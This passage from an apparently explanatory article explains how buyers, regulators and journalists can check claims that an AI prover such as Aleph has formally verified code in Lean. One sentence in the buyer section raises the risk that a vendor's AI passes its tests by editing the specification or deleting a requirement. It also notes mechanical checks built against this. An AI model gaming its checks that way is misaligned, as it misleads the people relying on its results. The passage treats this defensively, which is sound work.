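| Exact property | "Code correctness", meaning that the code meets its specification | Unknown until a specification exists |
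| Object and version | Smart contracts and programs in Rust or Go; no particular program | Unknown |
| Inputs covered | "Every execution path" | Known only as a general promise |
| Model | A translation of the code into Lean | Partly known; who checks the translation is unknown |
| Assumptions | The translation must express the intended requirements | Partly known; compiler and hardware assumptions are unknown |
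| Checker | Lean 4 | Known, except for the version and any second kernel |
| Specification | AI automates up to 90 percent of the process and people oversee the rest | Author and reviewer unknown |
| Outside the boundary | What the customer intended but didn't specify | Otherwise unknown |
| Artifacts | Proofs in a public library; customers' own proofs are private | Partly known |
| Changes | No published terms for new proofs after an update | Unknown |

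Two of the unknown fields, the property and the object, are essential to a claim about any particular product. Their absence here isn't evidence that the company's work is poor, because a general description of a service can't name a customer's program, and the company may supply every missing detail in its contracts. But the slogan can't serve as the guarantee, so a buyer needs a sheet for its own code.

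There is decent evidence that Aleph can write the proofs. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* lists 27 contributions to ArkLib, with more than 12,000 lines of proof. ArkLib is a public Lean library about short cryptographic proofs. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, Ethereum's future computers will use these proofs to validate blocks of transactions. Engineers at the firm Runtime Verification also used Aleph, along with Harmonic's Aristotle, on production Rust code. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) explain in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that separate tools translated the Rust into Lean, public libraries supplied the specifications, and the AI provers filled in the proofs. The claim of "100% accuracy" could apply only to that last stage.

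The company's own results show why the earlier stages need a reviewer. By August 2026 Aleph had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems that researchers had translated into Lean by hand. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that in the process it corrected 28 of the formal statements, about 4 percent, because they didn't match the English. Staff checked each correction, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted them all. But Aleph could compare each Lean statement with the English problem, and the maintainers could confirm what they had meant. If a customer's requirements aren't written down, Aleph has nothing to compare the formal statements with.

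The blog post describes a similar correction. A lemma in a cryptography paper required a number system to have at least *e* elements. Aleph proved it only after changing the requirement to 2*e* + 1, because the argument rules out up to 2*e* choices and at least one must remain. The company explained what changed and why. Buyers should insist on the same explanation for every statement an AI agent edits, since a system that met the old condition might not meet the new one.

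### What a buyer can do

Before signing, a buyer can take a copy of the verified code, insert 20 faults like those that have harmed it in the past, and ask the vendor to rerun the proofs without changing the specification. If a proof still succeeds, the property doesn't cover the fault, the fault is outside the verified boundary, or nobody is running the proof. The buyer can also include a few harmless rewrites. If the proofs fail on those too, the buyer learns how much proof repair ordinary updates will require.

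If the proofs catch all 20 faults, the buyer can be 95 percent confident only that they miss less than about 14 percent of such faults. The exercise would take a programmer two or three days, which costs about $3,000 to $5,000 at $200 an hour. (That rate, and the other estimates based on it, are rough.)

The buyer should also make sure that the vendor's AI can't pass the test by editing the specification or deleting a requirement. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes automatic checks built to prevent both, on the sensible principle that mechanical checks are better than instructions in a prompt.

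The buyer should require the specification, the proof files, the build script, the exact tool versions and the log of the last run. Providing these should take almost no work if the vendor has them. A vendor that wants to keep the proofs secret can let an outside expert rerun them under a confidentiality agreement.

**Write the sheet into the contract.** The contract can define "verified" as whatever the attached sheet lists, so that nobody has to argue later about a slogan. Four terms matter most:

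- The vendor reruns the proofs for every release and supplies the log. Urgent security patches can ship first, with the proof to follow within, say, 14 days.
- The vendor tells the buyer promptly if a proof fails or somebody finds an error in the specification.
- The vendor is liable if the sheet is false. If an assumption fails, the loss falls on whichever side controlled it, such as the buyer for an unpatched processor.
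- The buyer keeps the specification and proofs if the vendor closes or the contract ends.

Vendors will resist the liability term, and many software contracts limit damages to about a year's fees. A vendor's refusal to accept more liability doesn't show that the proof is bad, because lawyers routinely refuse such terms. But a buyer shouldn't pay much extra for a "guarantee" that provides no remedy if it fails.

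The contract should also state the price of new proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports that its proofs took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in recorded AI fees, after people had supplied the requirements and a trusted library. Those fees exclude the people's work, which may cost far more. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews with 30 practitioners, identifies proof maintenance as an underexplored obstacle to using deductive verification.

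*Verification is Engineering* (2020), a talk by the verification company Galois, adds a question that buyers may forget to ask: how can they share the proof's value with their own customers? A bank that installs a verified library will probably repeat the claim in its brochures, so it needs permission to show the sheet.

An outside audit costs more and may deliver less than the buyer expects. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains that a few weeks is rarely enough to connect a specification, a model and the deployed code. The firm therefore uses formal methods mainly to find faults and to decide where its people should look. Hiring two specialists for three weeks would cost about $48,000, which makes sense for a payment system but not for a calendar app.

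### What a regulator can do

A regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for all ten fields and the confidential files behind them, then commission an independent rerun. It must guard against a company submitting clean source code for checking and shipping something else. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* proposes a cryptographic protocol to prevent this without exposing trade secrets. The protocol requires that the verdict and the shipped program come from the same source code, and that the customer learn nothing about that code beyond what the program and the verdict already reveal. A certification agency can take the customer's place in the protocol.

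If the company will show the agency its source code, the check is easier, because the agency can compile the code itself and compare the result with the file that customers receive. This works only if the same source always compiles to an identical file. Many projects can arrange this, but not all have.

Rerunning the proofs is usually cheaper than reading the specification. A rerun would take two days of a programmer's time, or about $3,200, plus the hire of a large computer for the biggest proofs. At 200 lines an hour, reading the roughly 26,000 trusted lines behind DeepMind's Signal proofs would take 130 hours and cost $26,000. That is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, but too much to spend on every start-up that makes bold claims. A regulator could reasonably require only the sheet from most vendors and save the reruns for products that can injure people or lose them a great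 deal of money.

Afterwards, the regulator can publish the sheet and mark each field as public, checked in confidence or unchecked. Outsiders would then know which parts they are trusting the regulator to have checked.

### What a journalist can do

A journalist with three hours can't rerun a proof, but can send five questions:

1. What exactly did you prove, and about which program and version?
2. Which parts of the product does the proof leave out?
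3. What does it assume?
4. Who wrote the statement you proved, and which outsider has reviewed it?
5. Where are the files, and who outside the company has rerun the check?

The next step is to send the answers and the main theorem to one independent expert and ask whether the headline follows from them. This takes an hour or two and is usually free. In that time, an expert can often spot a condition missing from the theorem, but can't review thousands of lines.

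The independence of sources needs checking. The Aleph page that lists the ArkLib contributions also has a section headed "what experts say". The first endorsement there is from Michael Freedman, a Fields medalist whose affiliation the page gives as Logical Intelligence. The second is from an outside mathematician, Sergey Galkin, but it concerns an algebra proof and doesn't mention software. Rivals can be excellent sources, as Kobeissi was on libcrux, provided the article identifies them as rivals.

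For the headline, "proved that" is safer than "proved safe", because the writer then has to finish the sentence with a property.

| Too broad | Accurate |
|---|---|
| AI proves 123 software libraries correct | AI proves that 239 test programs won't crash |
| Google proves Signal is secure | Google proves that core protections in Signal's code work for one-to-one chats |
| Start-up's AI guarantees perfect code | Start-up's AI writes proofs that code meets its specification |

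The article itself should then give the main conditions, such as the 64 MB limit on inputs in the first example. If Lean has accepted the proof, the journalist doesn't need to write that the company "claims" to have proved the theorem. That word is for statements that go beyond the theorem, such as a promise that customers' money is safe.

If the company doesn't answer in time, the journalist can write that the company "did not provide the theorem before publication". That is accurate and doesn't imply that the theorem is missing or false.
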